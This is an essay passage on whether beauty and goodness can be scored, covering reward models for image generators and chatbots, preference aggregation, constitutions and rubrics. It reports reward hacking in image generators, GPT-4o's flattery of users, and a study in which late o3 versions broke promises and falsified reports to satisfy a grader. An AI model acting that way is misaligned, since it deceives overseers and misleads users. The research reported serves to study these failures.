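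He contrasts these words with "intelligent". Nobody can list everything that makes a person intelligent, but being good at chess always counts in favour of it, and a person with enough abilities of this kind is undeniably intelligent. Features of artworks don't add up like this. A regular metre makes one poem powerful and another monotonous. Pale colours and slim lines are as typical of insipid pictures as of delicate ones, so adding more of them may make a picture insipid instead of delicate. McDowell later made a similar claim about kindness.

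Sibley allows some exceptions. A description can rule out an aesthetic term, since a painting whose colours are all pale pastels can't be garish. He grants in a footnote that describing a face as having one red, rheumy eye, a wart-covered nose and a greenish pallor may be enough to establish that it is ugly. For some glassware, thinner may always mean more delicate. He considers such cases rare and untypical.

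Birkhoff's formula is the kind of recipe that Sibley says cannot work. It may work for polygons, which are about as simple as Sibley's glassware, but poems are harder. Birkhoff subtracts points for what Douchová lists as "unpleasant repetition". Somebody has to use taste to tell whether a poem's repetition is unpleasant or powerful, and the formula was supposed to make taste unnecessary.

Schmidhuber's theory handles the two poems better. Compression depends on the whole poem and on the reader, so a regular metre could help a reader discover a pattern in one poem and add nothing new to another. But a person without taste could still measure the number of bits. Suppose two drawings each take a viewer 500 bits to describe and save the viewer 100 bits. One may be graceful and the other merely neat, even though their numbers are the same. It still makes sense to ask whether either drawing is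 beautiful, much as Moore asked whether pleasant things are good.

Sibley's argument is weaker against a more modest version of Schmidhuber's theory. The hope of learning something may be part of why people keep looking at a drawing, even if "beautiful" doesn't mean "rewarding to learn". Compression progress would then partly explain a motive, and an agent could have that motive without knowing what "graceful" means.

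Sibley also allows that someone might learn from examples, as a program might learn most of a table of verdicts on generous acts. He imagines a man with no taste who studies which things people call delicate and works out rules from them. The man often gives the right verdict by intelligent guessing. But Sibley thinks the man doesn't know what delicacy is, and that a slight change in an object could make his verdict wrong at any time.

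### Training on people's choices

Developers of image generators have built programs that resemble Sibley's man without taste. One widely used scorer, Aesthetic Score, is a small neural network that predicts how attractive an image is. Two others, HPS and ImageReward, were trained on people's preferences among images. None of them needs a definition of beauty, and developers can use any of them as a reward.

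Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, checked such scorers against human labels. They collected 202 pairs of images made from the same prompts. In each pair, people had judged one image sound and the other visibly faulty, with distorted objects for example. Giving the sound image the higher score counted as agreement with the human label, and a tie counted as half.

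| Scorer | Sound image scored higher | Tie | Faulty image scored higher | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Guessing would give 0.5, so HPS did barely better than chance and Aesthetic Score did worse. Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward to detect such faults, so its lead is unsurprising. The test covers only faults, so a scorer that misses a bent tennis racket might still rank two undistorted pictures by beauty as people would. But the results fit Sibley's warning about slight changes, since a small distortion can spoil a picture without changing its score much.

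Such mistakes matter more when a generator learns to exploit them. Hong and colleagues trained the image generator Janus-Pro to maximise its HPS score. Its HPS and Aesthetic Score results rose, but its scores for including the right objects in the right places fell. The pictures became vivid and then unrealistically saturated. They also contained duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. All the existing rewards the researchers used led to faults of this kind. Adding a second reward, for objects that a detector could recognise, only partly helped.

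The saturated colours fit Sibley's observation that joyous and fiery pictures share many of their typical features with garish and gaudy ones. A scorer that has learned to associate bright colours with attractive pictures may be accurate for most pictures people make, but a generator that keeps brightening its colours to raise the score will eventually produce something garish.

*Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports the same pattern. When the random numbers from which a generator makes a picture were adjusted to raise its Aesthetic Score, that score rose, but the scores from ImageReward and HPS, which were not targets, fell. Requiring the adjusted numbers to keep looking random prevented this. The requirement stops the generator from making unusual pictures that the scorer misjudges, but does not improve the scorer's ability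 to judge beauty.

Optimising a score isn't always harmful. On a separate benchmark called WISE, training on HPS improved Janus-Pro's pictures in all three of the qualities measured. Adding ArtifactReward then made them more realistic but less attractive:

| Training | Match to prompt | Realism | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |

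WISE's overall score gives 70% of the weight to matching the prompt, 20% to realism and 10% to attractiveness. Adding ArtifactReward raises that score from 0.359 to 0.380. If attractiveness had 70% of the weight and matching the prompt had 10%, the same change would lower the score from 0.548 to 0.528. Even when a model has learned to measure beauty, the designer still has to decide how much weight to give it.

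Some researchers have responded by returning to written rules. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports that standard scorers overrate pictures with bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and compositions centred on people. In one example, a picture optimised for a newer version of HPS scored highly even though it did not match parts of the prompt. The paper proposes scoring pictures against an explicit list of criteria. This works well when the prompt is for a bird above a pair of scissors, because anyone can see whether the bird is there, but if Sibley is right, nobody can write a list of criteria for whether the bird is graceful.

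## Goodness scored by a model trained on human judgements

Just as developers of image generators can't write down what makes a picture beautiful, chatbot developers can't write down what makes an answer good. They instead train a reward model to predict people's judgements and use its scores as the reward for training the chatbot. Years before any company did this, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a short formula for human values would fail and that machines would have to learn those values from people.

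### What a short formula leaves out

In Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a person whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre. The building explodes and throws her body a long way. The person could add that the mother must survive, but the wish would still allow a rescue that left her badly burned. Each correction reveals something else the person cared about but hadn't thought to mention.

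Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, applied this kind of reasoning to people who propose a simple design for an AI that does good. In his view, human values have many parts that don't reduce to one another. The philosopher William Frankena listed things worth wanting for their own sake, including health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty. According to Arbital's *Complexity of value*, nobody could encode Frankena's list in one page of Python code, though the article concedes that settling this requires first settling what makes things valuable.

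A further claim is that leaving out one part of what people value can ruin everything. The Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value* compares this to getting one digit of a phone number wrong, which doesn't put you through to somebody 90% like your friend. A future with everything people value except novelty might consist of people reliving a single excellent experience for ever.

Whether one omission is so damaging depends on how values combine. Suppose an AI has 100 units of effort to divide among ten values. If the goodness of the result is the sum of the square roots of the ten amounts, an even split scores 10 × √10 = 31.6. An AI whose formula omits novelty spends nothing on it and gives the other nine values 11.1 units each, which scores 9 × √11.1 = 30, a loss of about 5%. If goodness is the product of the ten amounts, the same omission reduces it to zero. The endless replay suggests that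 novelty works more like a factor in the product. Other items on Frankena's list, such as a good reputation, look more like terms in the sum, since a world in which nobody had a reputation could still be fairly good.

In his 2011 paper, Yudkowsky recommended that a machine learn human values in detail and then refine them. He didn't think this would be easy either. In an essay for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he imagined designers who show an AI pictures of happy, smiling people as examples of what is valuable. At first the AI makes people smile, and the method seems to work. Once the AI is powerful enough, it fills the universe with microscopic smiley faces.

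### Turning choices into scores

Most people would struggle to say how good an answer is on a scale, but they can usually say which of two answers is better. The standard rule for turning such choices into scores comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the probability *p* that a rater picks the first is

p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

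and rearranging this gives the gap between the scores:

a − b = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Raters who prefer the first answer | Odds | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

The same arithmetic gave the gap of 1.65 between cooking an onion and sharing it. Here a neural network takes the question and the answer and produces the score, and training adjusts the network until its gaps match the raters' choices as closely as possible. It can then score answers that no rater has seen. The network usually starts as a language model, so it already contains much information about what people care about. Nobody has to list the mother's burns, because raters will prefer the answer in which she has none.

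A reward model trained on human comparisons between answers learns only the differences between their scores, so it can rank two bad answers but has no score that means "good enough".

Different kinds of disagreement can also produce the same gap. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to give a new neighbour an expensive present. One answer encourages the gift, the other warns that it could burden the neighbour with a debt, and 60% of raters prefer the first. Perhaps those 60% grew up where a large gift is simply kind, the rest grew up with customs like those of the Gnau, and each rater would give the same verdict every time. Or perhaps every rater is unsure and would pick the first answer six times in ten. The gap is 0.41 in both cases. In the first case the chatbot is giving many users advice that would embarrass them in front of their neighbours, but in the second the choice of answer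 hardly matters. One judgement for each pair of answers cannot distinguish the two cases, but asking the same raters again would.

Training the chatbot then makes the majority's advantage larger. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the chatbot's original behaviour, and if the weight on that penalty is β, the best policy is to multiply the original odds of giving one answer over the other by

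e^(gap / β)

If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer and β is 1, it encourages the gift 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it encourages the gift in 98% of conversations and reflects the view of the 40% who disagreed in only 2%.

### Raters who want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model. It may be the rater's country, income or mood, or the instructions the rater was following.

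Their main example is a chatbot that advises American teenagers on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poor students pay for college. If 80% of users lose one point from hearing about the grant and 20% gain 20 points, mentioning it gains an average of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points per user. But 80% of users choose the answer that leaves it out, so the reward model scores that answer higher by ln 4, or 1.39. The comparisons record which answer each user preferred, but not how strongly.

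Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. Recovery is possible when the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, as it might if raters were merely careless. That assumption is usually false when people want different things.

The reward model recovers the Borda count, a voting rule. If raters see every pair of answers equally often, the highest score goes to the answer that wins the largest average share of its comparisons. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. B scores highest because it wins an average of 70% of its comparisons, while A wins 60%, even though most raters prefer A to B.

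| Answer | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most raters think A is better than either alternative. If the developer had left out C, A would have scored highest. So the score for a generous answer depends partly on which other answers the developer compared it with.

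Raters can also gain by lying. If the majority pretended B was the worst of the three, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this is a well-known weakness of the Borda count. This weakness probably matters little when the raters are paid strangers with no stake in the result, and much more if a government or political campaign can supply the raters.

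Giving strong preferences more weight would help the poor students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could go badly wrong. A few fanatics who would lose a thousand points from an answer could outweigh everyone else.

In 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. The researchers asked many participants to raise matters of values or controversy, where they expected cultures to disagree. Which models scored best depended partly on whose ratings the researchers counted. Even this sample leaned towards English speakers in richer countries.

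Such data may understate disagreement if the answers are too similar. If both answers take the same view of family duty, a rater who holds another view can only choose between them on other grounds, such as grammar. In 2025, Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. The researchers therefore prompted models to write deliberately different answers, and published almost 200,000 comparisons collected this way.

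### Keeping more than one standard

Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer rather than a single score. The distribution is narrow and centred near the middle of the scale if everybody finds the answer mediocre, and wide if half the raters love it and half detest it.

They tested this on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which some raters were instructed to judge which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The reward model doesn't receive the rater's instruction. The researchers then gave each scorer pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous help. One answer in each pair was safe and the other provided the dangerous help.

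| Scorer | Preferred the dangerous answer | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Spread of scores, both, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Spread of scores, both, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The scorer trained only on harm did no better than chance at recognising a helpful answer. Judging each answer by the low end of its predicted spread of scores led to about half as many failures as the ordinary combined scorer, and reduced helpfulness only slightly. Predicting a spread didn't help by itself, since using the average of the spread did worse than predicting a single score.

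This kind of caution makes sense when one side of a disagreement is warning about explosives. It is less attractive in the case of the expensive gift, where it would favour bland advice that nobody objects to.

Other proposals let somebody choose whose judgement counts. In "Jury Learning" (2022), Mitchell Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each individual rater would judge a comment, so that a designer could choose the mix of people on a jury and see its predicted verdict. When practitioners chose juries for detecting abusive comments, 14% of the verdicts changed. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers learn a separate reward for each group and train the chatbot to please the least satisfied group. If one answer scores 9 with the first group and 1 with the second, and another answer scores 4 with both, their method picks the second answer even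 though its total is lower. This protects minorities, but a small group that nothing satisfies would control every answer.

"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a chatbot could use several standards. It could lay out all the reasonable views, adopt whichever view the user asks for, or give each answer as often as the population would give it. For the expensive present, the first option gives the user both the case for the gift and the warning about debt, which is probably what a tactful friend would do. The second works well if the user says where the neighbour comes from. The third would be strange for advice, because chance would decide which four users in ten got the warning, but it would suit a researcher simulating a survey.

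Each option still requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. A chatbot that adopts any standard on request would have applied a slaveholder's ethics if a slaveholder had asked it to. Gabriel's question about who gets to choose the objectives also applies to who picks the jury.

### Principles and rubrics

Developers now also write down what the grader should reward. In 2022 Anthropic published a method called Constitutional AI, in which a language model reads two answers and a written principle and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Developers then train the reward model on these choices instead of human raters' choices. A written standard is easier to inspect, and developers can change it by writing a new sentence instead of collecting thousands of new judgements.

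The documents have since grown much longer. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and said that Claude uses it to produce training material, including rankings of possible answers. In the constitution, the company says it generally prefers good judgement and good values to strict rules. If it trained Claude always to recommend professional help when somebody raised an emotional subject, even when that wouldn't help them, Claude might learn more broadly that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Anthropic keeps absolute prohibitions for a few cases, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. It thinks firm rules are better where mistakes are very costly, where judgement may be unreliable, or where flexibility would invite manipulation.

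OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revised several times during 2025, is closer to a rulebook. It ranks instructions by their source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of businesses that build products on the model, then the user's. Much of its style advice is a set of defaults that users can change. It directs the model to follow the intention behind an instruction as well as the wording.

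McDowell would recognise the worry about rules, since he expected any code to produce verdicts that its own author found wrong. Anthropic's constitution also does not define "good", but uses the word in its ordinary sense, whatever that turns out to be. This avoids Moore's objection, but leaves somebody or something else to apply the word. When a model grades answers by such a document, the model's reading of "good" settles the disputed cases, and that reading comes from the text and ratings its developers trained it on.

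A rubric leaves less to interpretation. OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of medical advice, in May 2025. For this test, 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for judging answers in 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the answer's total points divided by the highest possible total.

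The same method could score advice about the ten units of food. Suppose a user asks what to do about a hungry neighbour, and the rubric gives 7 points for suggesting that the user share food, 3 for suggesting they ask what the neighbour would like, and −5 for lecturing the user about selfishness. An answer that suggests sharing and adds a lecture gets (7 − 5) / 10 = 0.2. Anyone can read this rubric and object to it. Stout might give most of the points to asking first, and Miller might want points for the giver's motive. Doctors disagree too, but they mostly share an aim and a body of evidence, which helps them agree on criteria.

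OpenAI made HealthBench to test models, but developers also use rubrics as rewards in training. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did so for its model Kimi K2, and its 2025 technical report shows how chatbots learn to exploit rubrics. Moonshot's rubrics call for clear and relevant answers. They also forbid the model to open with a compliment to the user or to explain why its own answer is good, since both tricks evidently impress a grader. Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may still favour answers that sound confident even when a question has no clear answer, which is a serious bias for questions about generosity.

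### What hard optimisation does to the score

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the general problem in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022). Testing thousands of answers on real people would have been expensive, so they let one large reward model stand in for people and called it the gold model. They trained other reward models on its judgements and then selected answers that those models scored highly. At first the gold score rose as well, and later it fell, even though the other models' scores went on rising. When they generated many answers and kept the best, the change in the gold score was close to

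gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the chatbot's original behaviour, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the gold score reaches 2.5 when *d* is 5 and is back at zero when *d* is 10. Larger reward models and more data put off the decline. In a real product there is no gold model to show the developer where the peak is.

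OpenAI passed such a peak in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, flatter its users and agree with almost anything they said. The company withdrew the update within days. It later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. Each thumbs-up was a sincere human judgement, but people like agreement, so a model trained on enough of their approval learns to agree with them.

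Besides learning what graders like, a chatbot can work out that there is a grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI, tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model that tries to please its grader can earn the same reward as one that tries to do what its developers intend, so the researchers told the two apart by changing what the model believed.

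The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and textbook pages. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers taught these preferences through training rather than stating them in the prompt because capable models often recognise such a statement as a test. They then gave both copies a programming task that required them to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, though they could finish only by using it.

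| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run meant to improve its abilities, without any safety training. A second test, in which a model could succeed only by falsifying a report to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

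The researchers also instilled beliefs about trivial points of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions of the model sided increasingly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, though the increase was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the model's choices between them changed much less, so training hadn't simply made it more obedient to authorities in general.

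Højmark and colleagues separately looked at models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. After that training, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for an open OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

All the evidence about the course of training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. In the promise test, for example, both sets of documents made the early version break promises less often than before, probably because so much of their text was about honesty. This effect can't easily explain why the difference between the two copies grew so much.

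The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed that honesty scored well. These results don't refute Turner's earlier argument that a trained agent will usually pursue something other than reward, because a model might seek high scores as a means to some other end, and the test can't distinguish that from seeking them for their own sake.

### Whether understanding is enough

When GPT-4 came out in 2023, it could discuss the burning building sensibly and would never have suggested an explosion. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that this should make Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute more optimistic. He granted that they had never expected a superintelligent machine to misunderstand people. But he thought they had described two hard problems: producing an explicit function that judges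 outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and making an AI care about maximising it. Barnett thought GPT-4 had nearly solved the first, because anybody can ask it whether an outcome is good and read the answer.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought the complexity of human value mattered because it gives designers more to get into the AI's preferences. They have to include every part of human value, and in his view getting something into an AI's preferences is much harder than getting it into its predictions.

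One commenter suggested that the target might now be small, since a short instruction in a program could call GPT and ask it what is good. Another replied that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and that nobody thinks this would make a powerful AI safe. Barnett's defenders found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slower than the AI and knows nothing about the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the AI's own thinking.

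Barnett seems right about the table of verdicts on generous acts. A language model can fill in most of it, including the difference between Stout's two lifts, and in 2011 nobody knew how to build a machine that could. But he treats finding a function that matches ordinary human judgement as the same problem as finding one that can be optimised safely. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's reward models matched the gold model's judgement well on ordinary answers but failed on the answers that optimisation found. A powerful AI that searched for the outcome GPT-4 rated highest would be searching where GPT-4's ratings are least reliable.

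A year later Barnett restated his point in terms of behaviour. He wrote that thinkers around 2015 had expected an AI to pursue a slightly wrong goal literally, but language models mostly do what their users mean. This is a better argument, because acting on someone's intentions takes more than understanding them. Several commenters also asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Vojta Kovarik was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences, but thought the more important question was whether they care robustly. A model that cared robustly would have no competing aims, and would still care in new situations and under much stronger optimisation.

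Højmark and colleagues give an example in which a model understood what its developers wanted but didn't do it. In one transcript, which they selected because it was striking, the late version of o3 recalls that OpenAI's leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure even if the task gets done, and concludes that honesty would mean admitting it can't finish. It then considers that the grader runs tests, which would fail, so it makes a promise and breaks it.

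The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* gives a reason for more hope. Language models learn what honesty and helpfulness are very early, so training can build their motives from those concepts. Natural selection couldn't do this with humans, whose ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness. The early version of o3 had the concept of honesty, yet further training made its promises depend more on the grader. But that run left out the safety training that is supposed to attach a model's motives to such concepts, so repeating the measurement on finished models would be a fairer test.
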